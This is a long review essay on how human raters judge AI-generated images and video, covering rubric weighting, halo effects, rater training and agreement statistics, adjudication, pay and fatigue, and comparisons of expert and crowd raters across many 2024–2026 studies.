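The word "overall" doesn't specify how much each criterion counts. The rubric in *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses one score for both visual quality and prompt alignment, without specifying how to trade one against the other. Some organisers do state which criterion comes first, but they don't all choose the same one. The MOSS-Image raters had to put faithfulness to the request first, whereas *Bias at the End of the Score* describes a dataset whose raters had to put image quality first. The bakery poster with the misspelled word could lose under the first instruction and win under the second.

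A weighted sum also assumes that raters can judge each criterion separately. A halo effect would violate that assumption, and it may explain why the experts' five scores in Qwen-Image-Bench were so similar.

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) measured a related effect. In the study, 47 participants ranked sets of four faces, some by "image fidelity/quality" and others by aesthetic preference. They were told that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. After ranking, all participants rated how attractive each face was.

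The researchers compared only the real photographs with each other, so that generation faults could not explain the result. Participants tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive, even when told to judge fidelity (p = 0.0018). The effect was stronger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028 for the difference), so asking for fidelity instead reduced the influence of attractiveness but did not remove it.

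In a simulated ranking, generated faces that were more attractive than the real ones led them by about 124 Elo points, which corresponds to winning two comparisons out of three. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller.

This is fairly good evidence that beauty affects judgments of quality, though better lighting could make a photograph look both sharper and more flattering. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so a high rank may have raised the later rating.

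The study doesn't test whether beauty also raises scores for prompt alignment. To find out, researchers could make plain and attractive versions of a scene with identical content, then have separate groups rate how well each matches the prompt. Any difference in the alignment scores would be a halo effect.

### What readers need in order to reweight

Readers can try their own weights only if a report publishes each model's score on every criterion. The report should also give the original rating scale, the conversion to a common scale, the official weights and the pass rate for each gate. Readers also need scores for individual prompts to calculate the uncertainty of a reweighted total. IMG.LY does much of this by releasing its prompts, images, scores and weights.

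A report could also state in one sentence the weight at which the winner changes, such as the 37% for text rendering. Buyers could then see whether the choice of weights matters for the leading models.

The overall vote is worth reporting alongside the separate scores, since it may reflect something that the criteria miss. *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's report on its image generator, gives separate results for overall preference, prompt alignment and visual appeal. The MOSS-Image vote combined faithfulness, rendering and layout in a single answer, so nobody can recalculate the ranking with more weight on layout.

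## How are raters trained and checked, and does it help?

Two people can apply the same written criteria differently, as Johnson and colleagues found when a second rater used their guide-cane rubric. Many teams therefore train raters before their votes count and check their work afterwards.

### From recruitment to the final score

Organisers first screen potential raters. For *EVALALIGN*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) needed people to answer detailed questions about generated images so they could train an automatic judge on the answers. They tested 29 candidates on ten qualities, including attention to detail and "aesthetic cognition", and chose ten of the candidates.

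Raters then receive instruction, usually with examples. In *EduIllustrate*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied illustrated explanations of school science problems, with diagrams that language models had drawn in code. They showed their 20 raters one good and one bad example for each criterion. Raters in *SVGFaith* (2026), a study of vector graphics generated from text, practised on pairs with predetermined answers. One pair contrasted a plain picture that matched the prompt with an ornate one that didn't. Raters started the actual evaluation once their answers matched the predetermined ones.

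Many teams also run trial rounds, in which raters judge a small batch, the organisers measure agreement, and everyone discusses the differences. A qualification test may follow. For *KnowVis*, a benchmark of how well image models handle factual knowledge, raters had to pass a test scored against reference answers after their training and trial round.

Organisers can hide check items among the ordinary ones during the real work. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, included three in each bundle of 30 posts. Each check item told the rater which label to select, and the study excluded anyone who failed two of the three. That rule would work badly for pairwise comparisons, because a rater clicking at random between two images would pass half the time. With ten checks and a pass mark of eight, only about 5% of random clickers would pass.

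Finally, at least two people judge each item, and someone reviews the cases on which they differ.

### The T2VHE protocol

The most detailed test of rater training for generated video comes from *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, which proposes a protocol called T2VHE (Text-to-Video Human Evaluation). The paper first reviews 89 papers on video generation published since 2016. Forty-four had no human evaluation. Of the other 45, ten trained their raters and two checked agreement between raters. Nine described the rating screen in detail, but none released its code.

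T2VHE raters compare two videos made from the same prompt on six criteria:

- Video quality: how realistic and beautiful the video is.
- Temporal quality: whether the subject, background and fine details stay consistent.
- Motion quality: whether movement looks natural, and whether there is enough of it.
- Text alignment: whether the objects and style match the prompt.
- Ethical robustness: whether the video avoids toxic, unfair or biased content.
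- Human preference: which video the rater prefers.

The developers call the first four objective and the last two subjective. That division is debatable, since "video quality" includes the beauty of each frame. For every criterion, the training gives raters two or three points to consider, each with an example and a worked analysis.

To test the training, the team generated videos with five models and arranged them in 2,000 pairs. Five raters from each of three groups judged every pair. Two groups were laboratory raters, whom the researchers had recruited directly. One of these had gone through the training, while the other was untrained and saw only the basic questions. The third group was crowd raters with Amazon's "Masters" badge.

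The table gives Krippendorff's alpha within each group and in panels that mixed laboratory and crowd raters.

| Criterion | Untrained lab | Trained lab | Untrained lab with crowd | Trained lab with crowd | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 0.224 | 0.339 | 0.185 | 0.411 | 0.451 |
| Temporal quality | 0.178 | 0.288 | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.369 |
| Motion quality | 0.164 | 0.321 | 0.088 | 0.338 | 0.249 |
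| Text alignment | 0.145 | 0.236 | 0.069 | 0.327 | 0.366 |
| Ethical robustness | 0.055 | 0.107 | −0.057 | 0.100 | 0.177 |
| Human preference | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.281 | 0.297 |

Trained laboratory raters agreed more than untrained ones on every criterion, although their highest agreement score was only 0.339. The trained raters ranked the five models in the same order as the crowd raters on all six criteria. The T2VHE team concluded that training makes laboratory raters about as good as experienced crowd raters.

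But the crowd raters had received the same training, so the comparison shows only that two groups with the same instructions give similar answers. Testing whether the instructions bring laboratory raters closer to the wider public would have required an untrained crowd group. Six of the paper's authors also helped with the rating, and people who wrote the definitions may apply them more consistently than other raters would.

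The model rankings also differed. On text alignment, VideoCrafter2 came second with untrained laboratory raters and last with trained ones, while Latte moved from fourth to second. The team thinks the untrained raters misread the definitions. That is plausible, but without reference answers for the videos, we can't tell which group was right.

### Ties and skipped pairs

To turn votes into scores, T2VHE uses a model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. It extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties:

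P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + λpⱼ)

P(tie) = (λ² − 1)pᵢpⱼ / ((pᵢ + λpⱼ)(λpᵢ + pⱼ)).

Here pᵢ is the strength of model i, and λ, which is at least 1, reflects how readily raters call a tie. When λ is 1, ties never happen and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. If λ were 1.5, two equal models would each win 40% of the time and tie 20% of the time. Trained laboratory raters gave Runway's Gen-2 a preference score of 2.96 and Pika 1.24. With the same λ, Gen-2 would win 61% of comparisons between the two, Pika would win 22%, and 17% would be ties.

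Rao and Kupper's model, unlike the half-win rule in the MOSS-Image vote, can predict how often raters will see no difference. But it uses the same λ for every rater, and raters can differ a lot in how often they call ties, as the painting experts did.

Since the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of models, T2VHE has an optional procedure that skips comparisons with a fairly predictable result:

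1. Software scores every video on seven automatic measures.
2. Raters judge 200 pairs, starting with the prompts on which the models' automatic scores are closest. Their votes give each model an initial strength.
3. The remaining pairs come in batches of 80. The software skips some of them at random, mostly pairs in which one model is much stronger than the other.
4. The software updates the strengths as votes come in, and the evaluation ends once the rankings have stayed the same for several batches.

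On average, each rater judged 1,068 of the 2,000 pairs, and the rankings matched those from the full set on all six criteria.

About three quarters of the skipped pairs involved Gen-2, whose large lead made its results easy to predict. With five closely matched models, organisers would probably skip fewer pairs, because few results would be predictable. Stopping when the ranking looks stable would also be riskier, because two nearly equal models can stay in the same order for a while by chance.

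### Practising until the raters agree

Tan and colleagues put their ten raters through nine trial rounds on 50 images. After each round they calculated Cohen's kappa and held a meeting to explain the guidelines again. Kappa reached 0.681 in the last round.

Without figures for the earlier rounds, it is unclear how much the practice helped. Organisers who stop after a good round will tend to overstate agreement, because a good result is partly luck. If the raters saw the same 50 images in every round, remembering them would also have raised agreement.

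During the actual rating, four experts inspected random samples of the work when the raters were 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way through. They rejected 423 items at the first inspection, 112 at the second and none after that, and the raters redid the rejected items. Tan and colleagues mention samples of 1,000 images. If each sample was that size, the experts rejected 42% of the first one, even though the raters had recently agreed well with each other.

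*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which concerns software agents rather than images, did not train raters towards a target level of agreement. The plan, set in advance, was to hold a single meeting if agreement was low and then have both raters repeat the task. Raw agreement rose from 65.0% to 74.2%, and the study held no further rounds and kept the original labels. Kappa in the repeat was only 0.306, which is much lower than 0.681 but easier to trust.

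In *RoboJudge* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 20 raters practised scoring generated videos of robots and human hands from 1 to 5 on whether the physics was believable and whether the task followed the instruction. Over four rounds of 100 practice videos, exact agreement rose from 32.8% to 52.9%, and agreement within one point rose from 76.2% to 92.1%. Random scoring would give 20% exact agreement and 52% agreement within one point. This is good evidence that practice helps with such judgments, although a group that practised without feedback might also have improved.

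### What happens to the disagreements

Even well-trained raters disagree on some items, and organisers can add ratings, settle the matter by discussion or throw some ratings out.

In *EvalMuse-40K* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2024), three raters scored each of 40,000 generated images from 1 to 5 on how well it matched its prompt, and another person checked the quality of the work. When the highest and lowest scores differed by two points or more, the team collected more ratings, so each final score is the average of three to six ratings.

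Suppose the original scores are 2, 3 and 5, and three more raters all give a 3. The average moves from 3.33 to 3.17, and the 5 still counts. If the team had deleted the 5 as an outlier, the average of the other two scores would have been 2.5. Extra ratings are a sensible way to spend money, because they go to the images with the least certain scores and the team doesn't have to assume that the unusual rater was wrong.

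*KnowVis* used discussion only for the larger disagreements between raters. Three raters independently scored each image for quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction. They gave identical scores on 57.0% of the items and differed by one point on 30.2%. The remaining 12.8%, where scores differed by two points or more, went to review and adjudication, in which the team settled on a final score. The team set these rules before the rating began.

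The team rightly calculated its alpha of 0.717 from the original scores, before any adjudication. Suppose two raters each pass about half of 100 posters and agree on 80 of them. Their kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6. They then discuss the other 20 and settle 15. If the organisers recalculate kappa with 95 matching answers, they get 0.9, but nothing suggests that the raters would agree any better on the next 100 posters, which is what readers usually want to know.

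Still, the *KnowVis* figure may be somewhat high for another reason. The raters worked independently of each other, but the rating screen showed them all the same evidence from an AI judge.

*SVGFaith* also reports agreement before adjudication, with an alpha of 0.568 on 2,000 pairs. The calculation includes 28 pairs that the team could not settle even through adjudication. Leaving them out would have overstated the raters' consistency.

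Discarding dissenters inflates agreement even more directly. If five people toss coins to choose between two images and the organisers delete the minority votes on each pair, the remaining votes will agree perfectly. Removing whole raters also inflates agreement, but less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of German TikTok comments, one rater passed the attention checks but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the others on one of the two questions. The researchers excluded this rater, perhaps rightly. The rater could have misunderstood the question, but could also have read the comments differently. A report should give agreement with and without such a person.

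*EduVQA* (2026), a study of generated educational videos, reports rater agreement that is inflated in two ways. The researchers removed outlying ratings before measuring how well each rater's scores correlated with the group average, and found average rank correlations of 0.810 for perceptual quality and 0.759 for prompt alignment. A group average also normally includes the rater's own scores, which guarantees some correlation. If k raters gave unrelated scores with the same spread, each would still correlate with the average at 1/√k, or 0.32 for ten raters.

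### Does training teach raters the organisers' taste?

Raters may agree more after training because they notice faults they used to miss. They may also agree more because they have learned what the organisers like, in which case their ratings reflect the preferences of fewer people.

The aesthetics rubric in *KnowVis* illustrates this worry. Its top score calls for refined composition, a clear visual hierarchy and cohesive colours, so a deliberately chaotic collage would score badly even if many people liked it. Raters who follow the rubric closely could agree about the collage, but their agreement wouldn't tell us much about what other viewers would think.

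T2VHE also shows signs that training affects preference. Its last criterion is which video the rater prefers, and on this the trained laboratory raters reversed the untrained raters' order for the bottom three models. VideoCrafter2 went from third to fifth and Latte from fifth to third. The scores were close, so this may partly be chance. But the trained raters had also been told to consider the other five criteria when stating a preference, which could easily have changed their answers.

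A common reply is that training suits factual criteria better than aesthetic ones. If the bakery poster should have three croissants, teaching raters to count them makes their ratings more accurate without suppressing any legitimate opinion. The question of whether early light is prettier than flat light has no comparable right answer. Tan and colleagues asked mostly factual questions, such as whether a hand has five fingers, and told their raters that the standard was universal.

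This principle is convincing, but there is little evidence that training raises agreement more on factual criteria than on subjective ones. Bi and colleagues gave their raters extra training on the layout and visual consistency of diagrams, because these had proved the most subjective criteria. Alpha was still only 0.32 and 0.30 on these two, compared with 0.80 on whether the diagrams matched the problem. However, there was no untrained group, so the factual question may have been easier to agree on from the start. An earlier trial on five explanations had given an alpha above 0.60 across all the criteria, which is a good reason not to rely on such small trials.

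Raters sometimes answer the same subjective question differently the second time. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), raters marked errors in spoken descriptions of videos and later repeated some of the work. Their kappa with their own earlier answers was between 0.56 and 0.72 for ungrammatical language but 0.04 for missing context. More training might make raters more consistent on missing context, though the category may also need a better definition.

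The T2VHE figures are the most direct test because they compare trained and untrained raters on each criterion. In the laboratory groups, alpha was higher with training by nearly the same amount on text alignment (0.091) and personal preference (0.089). In the mixed panels, the gains were 0.258 on text alignment and 0.114 on personal preference, which fits the reply much better. The evidence is mixed, and it comes from one study with five raters per laboratory group.

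The stronger reason to treat the criteria differently is that higher agreement is clearly an improvement only when there is a right answer. Organisers can train raters thoroughly to spot misspelled words and malformed hands. For aesthetics, it seems wiser to explain the task and what to ignore, then spend the remaining money on a larger and more varied group of raters. T2VHE similarly concedes that crowd raters' diverse backgrounds suit subjective criteria better.

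Researchers could test the objection directly by training two groups of raters with different examples of good taste, such as minimalist posters for one group and crowded, colourful posters for the other. If the groups then preferred different models, the training would have shaped their taste.

### Pay, fatigue and careless answers

T2VHE paid crowd raters five cents per pair of videos. To earn $10 an hour, a rater would have to watch both videos and answer six questions every 18 seconds. Pay like this rewards skimming. Organisers can reject answers that arrive implausibly fast, but a careless rater can evade this check by waiting before clicking.

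The team limited each crowd rater to 250 pairs to maintain quality. The laboratory raters without the skipping procedure had no such limit. Each judged all 2,000 pairs, which means 12,000 answers and, at 30 seconds a pair, nearly 17 hours of work. Repeating a few early pairs near the end would show whether tired raters had become less consistent.

Standards can also drift over longer periods. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one rater rescored some of the images after six months. Agreement between the two sets of scores was 0.54 on weighted kappa, which penalises small differences less than large ones. Most differences were small, but the rater had become more critical of errors in how the images represented the community. Because this result comes from only one rater, it can't show how much people usually drift.

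A newer problem is that some raters may be AI agents. These agents can now pass ordinary attention checks about as well as people, according to work reviewed in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026). In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers reported seeing answers written by language models. Of those 44, 63.6% mentioned an AI-like writing style, the most common clue.

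Automated votes are harder to spot than automated written answers, because a choice between image A and image B has no writing style. It is unclear how common they are in image evaluations. They could make the data look better, because copies of the same AI model would probably agree with each other more than people do. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* prohibited AI use, blocked known browser agents and flagged raters who copied text. Blocking agents seems the most useful of these measures for image votes, since there is little text to copy.

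Organisers sometimes use AI in the rating process. Ma and colleagues had three AI models propose scores for more than 12,000 videos, which would be used to train an automatic judge, and asked people to review and revise the average. This saves time, but a tired rater can accept the proposed score without checking it. For the 800 videos in their test set, people scored from scratch, a second rater reviewed each score, and an expert made the final decision.

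## How do expert raters differ from crowd raters?

Experts cost more than crowd raters, and organisers usually hire them because they assume experts are better judges. That could mean that experts agree with each other more or that they prefer different outputs, and either can be true without the other. Ten designers might split evenly over the two bakery posters while ten passers-by all choose the one with the early light. If both groups instead chose that poster eight to two, the organisers could have hired the cheaper group.

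Few studies show experts and crowd raters the same images and ask them the same question, which would be the cleanest way to compare them. Most of the evidence comes from experts alone, and it gives no good reason to think that designers agree more about how good an image looks than other people do. Experts do seem better at recognising what an image is supposed to show.

### How far ten designers agreed

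For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues had four image models (FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite) make posters, flyers, logos and other graphics. Ten graphic designers with four to ten years' experience judged the results in two groups of five. The first group read prompts that described the style and judged mostly aesthetic criteria. The second read prompts that described the layout and contents and judged mostly whether the image followed the prompt.

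Each criterion had its own 80 prompts. The designers compared the four unlabelled images in pairs, without the option of a tie, and the team turned each designer's choices into a ranking. The designers earned about $90 an hour and had roughly two minutes per prompt, so haste and poor pay probably don't explain any disagreement.

The table gives the average Kendall's tau (τ) between two designers' rankings. The third column gives the share of image pairs that two designers put in the same order, which is (1 + τ) / 2. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the majority votes formed a cycle.

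| Criterion | Mean tau | Same order | Prompts with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First group** | | | |
| Overall preference | 0.159 | 58.0% | 15.0% |
| Mood and tone | 0.147 | 57.4% | 12.5% |
| Visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 56.4% | 8.7% |
| Typographic craft | 0.119 | 56.0% | 7.5% |
| Colour harmony | 0.103 | 55.2% | 13.8% |
| **Second group** | | | |
| Text as requested | 0.224 | 61.2% | 6.2% |
| Layout as requested | 0.182 | 59.1% | 15.0% |
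| Overall preference | 0.163 | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| Colours as requested | 0.144 | 57.2% | 11.3% |
| *Random answers* | 0 | 50% | 21.1% |

The five designers agreed slightly more often than chance on every criterion. Overall, they split three to two on 46.6% of the pairs and were unanimous on only 17.3%. The low cycle rates are consistent with a weak shared ranking and a lot of individual variation, but they don't rule out two groups with opposing preferences.

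The designers agreed most about whether the requested text was there and correctly spelled, and least about whether the colours went well together, as one would expect if facts are easier to agree on than taste. The comparison is imperfect because different designers judged the two criteria, on different prompts. But agreement on overall preference was almost the same within each group, so one group was probably not much more like-minded than the other.

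Professionally trained designers still disagreed on some factual questions. They also judged whether each image contained a "hallucination", meaning something that differed from the request or was unrelated to it. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.141 in one group and 0.165 in the other. One designer found major hallucinations in 3% of the images and another in 26%. Most of the disagreement was over whether a small departure from the prompt was a minor hallucination or none at all. A more precise rubric might have settled this.

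Zhu and colleagues collected 3,600 individual rankings from five designers, covering 80 prompts and nine criteria, and found no case in which a designer preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Random clicking would have produced some of these contradictions, so the designers were certainly not clicking at random. But the paper also describes them as choosing until their ranking was settled. If the software skipped comparisons whose result it could infer, some contradictions could not have appeared in the data.

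### The odd one out

In each group, one designer seemed to disagree with the others more than the rest did. In the first group, the pair of designers who disagreed most included the same person on all five criteria. In the second, that pair included the same person on three of the four criteria.

The first pattern is probably real. If the pair that disagreed most on each criterion were random, some designer would appear in all five pairs about 5% of the time. The second pattern is much weaker, because some designer would appear in at least three of four pairs about 75% of the time by chance.

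Zhu and colleagues suggest giving such a designer's votes less weight or collecting a second round, rather than excluding the person. A second round seems better. If the designer gives the same answers again, the difference is one of taste, and giving those votes less weight would make the panel appear to agree more than the profession does.

### Designers, sushi and films

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues calculated the same statistics for three other collections of preferences. The first contains about 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and the second contains film ratings from the website MovieLens. The third is the test set of HPSv2, a collection of human rankings of generated images, whose raters the paper calls crowdworkers. The team repeatedly drew five people and four items from each collection to match its own panels.

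| Preferences | Mean tau | Same order | Cases with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.144 | 57.2% | 10.7% |
| Films | 0.216 | 60.8% | 14.6% |
| HPSv2 images, four best models | 0.302 | 65.1% | 6.0% |

The paper concludes that designers agree about graphic design roughly as much as people agree about films, but by mean tau their agreement is closer to people's agreement about sushi. Agreement is lower than for films on eight of the nine criteria, and on three of those eight (visual hierarchy, typographic craft and colour harmony) it is also lower than for sushi.

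The HPSv2 raters agreed more than the designers did on any criterion. The two studies differed in much more than their raters, so the higher agreement doesn't show that crowds are more reliable than experts.

The HPSv2 raters and the designers had different tasks. The HPSv2 raters ranked general pictures in styles such as photography, painting and animation, where a deformed face or a missing object can decide the ranking. The designers judged graphics, often on a single quality such as colour harmony.

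The studies also compared different models. HPSv2 covers nine image generators from 2023 or earlier. Zhu and colleagues dropped the five weakest, since raters easily agree that a very bad image is worse than a good one. The remaining four still had average ranks from 1.59 to 2.59, so raters clearly favoured some of them. The four models in the designers' study were released within about ten weeks of each other and probably differed less.

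A small difference in how clear the choices were would be enough to explain why the designers agreed less often than the HPSv2 crowd. If 70% of raters would pick the better image in a typical pair, two raters agree 58% of the time, as the designers did on overall preference. If 77.5% would pick it, two raters agree 65% of the time, as the HPSv2 crowd did. The designers' images and votes are due to be released, so another team could test this explanation fairly cheaply by showing the same images to crowd raters.

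### The same designers, different screens

*DesignPref* provides some evidence that agreement depends heavily on the material being rated. Its 20 designers, who voted on phone screens, had an average agreement of 62.4%, slightly higher than the *TASTE* designers' agreement on any criterion.

Peng and colleagues found 72.1% agreement for forms but only about 54% to 57% for login screens, camera screens, media players and pages of legal terms. The same 20 people rated everything, so differences between raters can't explain the gap. Part of the gap is chance, since each of the 20 types of screen had only about 30 pairs on average. But types with more agreement also got more "much better" votes (a correlation of 0.774), which suggests that raters agreed where one screen was clearly better.

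The designers used those words very differently. One chose a plain "better" on 6% of the pairs and another on 99.5%. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about the size of a difference from the first designer's "much better", though a "much better" from the second might be worth examining.

Experts also differ from one another in how strictly they score. In *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025), a study of pictures meant to accompany simplified texts, four experts scored images and texts on six qualities. One was generous throughout, another gave the lowest averages, and a third was severe about the visual qualities but lenient about ethics. Averaging over several experts helps, provided that all of them score every model. If the generous expert scores more of one model's images, its average will be inflated.

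The phone-screen designers gave understandable reasons for their choices on the pairs that divided them most. Some liked a calm screen with few options, while others found that underpowered and wanted more features in view. They also split over light and dark themes, and over large decorative pictures. Peng and colleagues used GPT-5 to group the comments, so the exact categories depend partly on the model. Still, professional designers often argue with clients about such choices, and more design training might not settle them.

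Speed may also have contributed to the disagreement. The team planned for the task to take about 90 minutes, and a designer who kept to that time would have spent an average of nine seconds on each pair. The designers had at least one year of professional experience and earned $15.55 an hour. The label "expert" covers a wide range of people and working conditions.

### What professionals agree on

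Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, tried to separate professional standards from personal taste. They recruited 28 professionals from 13 countries to judge AI-generated advertising images, brand images, product videos, landing pages and desktop apps. The tasks followed a design job through three stages: early ideas, a mock-up and final refinement. The professionals chose between paired outputs, scored each one from 1 to 5 for prompt alignment, usability and visual appeal, and explained their answers.

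The paper reports about 15,000 judgments, including 5,940 pairwise choices. The second figure seems to include each choice twice, since the win rates in the results table imply 495 rounds of six comparisons each, or 2,970 choices.

The professionals tended to agree about illegible text, a broken visual hierarchy and other technical failures. Once an output was competent, their choices depended more on aesthetic direction. One thought an advertisement looked "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap. Hopkins and colleagues report that agreement was consistently higher on prompt alignment than on visual appeal. Their results table gives alpha by model and stage rather than by criterion, so it doesn't show how large this difference was.

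The findings on visual hierarchy and those from *TASTE*, where it was among the criteria with the least agreement, can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Designers can easily agree that a poster fails if nobody can find the date on it, and still disagree about which of two readable posters guides the eye better. An evaluation of strong models contains more choices of the second kind.

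Agreement also changed over the course of a job. The measure here is Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the raters give the same ranking. Unlike tau, it doesn't average 0 for random answers. With m raters, chance gives about 1/m, which is 0.2 for five. The average rank correlation between two raters is

r̄ = (mW − 1) / (m − 1),

and the table gives it in brackets, on the assumption that each W covers five raters.

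| Output | Early ideas | Mock-up | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images | 0.345 (0.18) | 0.436 (0.30) | 0.549 (0.44) |
| Landing pages | 0.484 (0.36) | 0.293 (0.12) | 0.333 (0.17) |

For advertising images, agreement among the professionals rose as the task became more specific, and comments about typography went from 3% of the total at the first stage to about 34% at the last. For landing pages, agreement fell. By the last stage, all four models averaged between about 3.9 and 4.4, and because every page was good enough to use, the professionals increasingly justified their choices by personal preference. So the same kind of expert can look reliable or unreliable depending on how many of the outputs have obvious faults.

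Standards and taste are also less separate than the paper's main argument implies. At the refinement stage, scores for usability and visual appeal correlated at 0.818, which could mean that attractive designs really were more usable or that there was a halo effect. The agreement figures are also unstable. Alpha for individual models ranged from −0.134 to 0.770, with many values near zero, partly because each alpha compares only one model's outputs and so leaves out differences between models on which raters might have agreed. Each alpha also rests on only a few prompts per stage.

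Both studies have a commercial connection to Contra, a network of freelance creative professionals. Contra employed the whole team behind the creativity benchmark and three of *TASTE*'s six authors, and it recruited the raters for both studies. Its research arm runs paid evaluations with people from the network, so it benefits if developers believe that expert disagreement is valuable information that ordinary preference data can't replace. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the creativity benchmark's votes are public, but neither study included a group of crowd raters, which would have tested the claim.

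### When the best images are all good

A panel of experts can also fail to separate two competitors even when the experts don't disagree very much. In August 2026, the image company Everypixel ran a blind test in which 13 production professionals made 863 pairwise choices across 48 commercial scenes. The test compared real photographs with images from the models GPT Image 2, FLUX.2 Klein 9B and Qwen Image 2.

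Rebules (2026), in *Best AI Image Models 2026*, reports that GPT Image 2 ranked above the photographs overall. In direct comparisons between the two, the professionals chose the photograph as more plausible 51.7% of the time, with a confidence interval that included 50%. GPT Image 2 can rank higher overall without a clear lead in these comparisons because the ranking also counts how it and the photographs each fared against the other two models.

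Rebules introduces the test by saying that people stop agreeing once image models become good enough, but the 51.7% can't show that. A result near 50% could mean that all 13 professionals agreed on every scene, preferring the photograph in about half of them and GPT Image 2 in the rest, or that they split seven to six on every scene. Readers would need the votes for each scene to tell these cases apart.

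The test was also fairly small. If the 863 choices were spread evenly over the six possible match-ups, each had about 144, which gives a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points even before allowing for repeated raters and scenes. The test could have missed a moderate advantage for either side. Everypixel sells image generation, and the article links to the models on its own platform.

*DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including two versions of GPT-Image-2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro, with posters and other designs that had won professional awards. All six scored below the winners on creative originality. A model judge gave those scores, so we don't yet know whether designers would agree.

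### When both groups answer the same question

The most direct comparison of experts and crowds comes from work on personalised images. *PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a generator that tries to match a user's taste, using examples of images that the user liked and disliked. Raters compared the generator's images with those from six rival systems and picked the one that better fitted the user's examples, so they were judging by someone else's taste rather than their own.

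Fifteen experts with experience in visual design preferred the new system to each of its rivals more than 63% of the time. Fifty people from Prolific, a site that recruits participants for online studies, made 900 comparisons and favoured it much more strongly.

| Rival system | Crowd votes for the new system |
|---|---|
| Bagel | 78.7% |
| EasyRef | 88.0% |
| IP-Adapter | 88.7% |
| StyleAligned | 88.7% |
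| InstantStyle | 90.7% |
| ViPer | 97.3% |

On this evidence, the two groups would have picked the same winner. Mo and colleagues write that crowd raters are more likely than experts to rely on first impressions and obvious cues such as the colour palette. That might explain the crowd's larger margins, but they didn't test it. They also don't state that both groups saw the same pairs, so the crowd may have had easier ones.

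The vote shares also don't show which group's raters agreed with each other more often. With 89% of the crowd votes going to one side, two crowd raters must have agreed on at least about 80% of the pairs. The experts' 63% share guarantees only about 53% agreement, but their actual agreement could be far higher if they consistently favoured the new system on some pairs and its rival on others.

In a separate test, Mo and colleagues had ten experts predict which of two images a user would like, after seeing some of that user's likes and dislikes. The experts were right 98.7% of the time for simulated users, whose taste followed a fixed list of attributes, but only 57.6% of the time for real users, compared with 50% for guessing. Real people's choices are probably less consistent, and a few examples can't fully convey their taste. Even so, a panel of designers may not be able to tell an organiser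 what customers will like.

In the T2VHE study of generated video, crowd raters and trained laboratory raters also judged the same pairs, although the laboratory raters were not professional designers or film-makers. The crowd raters agreed with each other more than the laboratory raters did on five of the six criteria, so having researchers pick raters in person evidently doesn't guarantee more agreement.

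Experts have a clearer advantage when the task needs knowledge. *TangPoetryBench* (2026) tested images generated from classical Chinese poems. Five experts, all native speakers with at least a master's degree, gave 664 of the ratings, and crowd workers gave the rest. The experts were more accurate than the crowd workers in the part that tested whether the image was recognisable, scoring 82.7%. They had helped to write the rubric, which may have given them an advantage.

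Ordinary ratings missed faults that take more patience than expertise to find. The images were not supposed to contain the text of the poem, and the raters flagged 33 as containing it. A careful check of every image confirmed 21 of these and found another 20 that the raters had missed. For such faults, a systematic check by anyone who can read the language would probably be more useful than an expert's quick opinion.

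### Are they really answering the same question?

Experts and crowds may differ partly because organisers ask them different questions. In *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) invited 194 professionals to compare websites made by ten AI tools and asked which one they would be more likely to deliver to a client. This question was meant to measure professional standards rather than personal taste.

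A designer could answer that question by choosing a website they like less, because they know clients tend to prefer safer designs. A crowd rater who has never had clients would have to guess what a client wants. If the two groups chose different websites, it would be hard to tell whether they had different tastes or only different ideas of what clients want.

Jung and colleagues write that expert taste correlates only moderately with what lay users find appealing. They cite a 2003 study for this and had no lay group of their own, so the claim is weak evidence about today's AI-made websites. Their experts also had mixed backgrounds. The largest categories were designers (65.5%), researchers (60.3%) and web developers (57.2%), and many people belonged to more than one. The organisers asked each expert for 60 votes, but the 4,075 votes average only 21 per expert.

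The right raters for the bakery poster depend on what the baker needs to know. Designers can say whether the poster is ready to print and what needs fixing. People who walk past the shop can better say which version they would stop to read, and their answers count even if a designer could prove that the spacing is wrong.

### Whose taste?

Crowds and expert panels can both come from a narrow range of backgrounds. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) traces the human ratings behind the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, a widely used program that scores how attractive an image is. Many came from an English-language photography website and probably reflect the taste of Western photographers. Another dataset came from enthusiasts who rated AI-generated images, and the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of its ratings.

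This shows who gave the ratings, but not how other people would have rated the same images. Recent expert studies can't show that either. The ten designers in *TASTE* lived in eight countries, including Portugal and Pakistan, but all worked mainly in English and belonged to the same professional network. With about one designer per country, the study can't separate national differences from personal ones. Jung and colleagues also warn that their mostly English-speaking panel may have favoured culturally specific designs.

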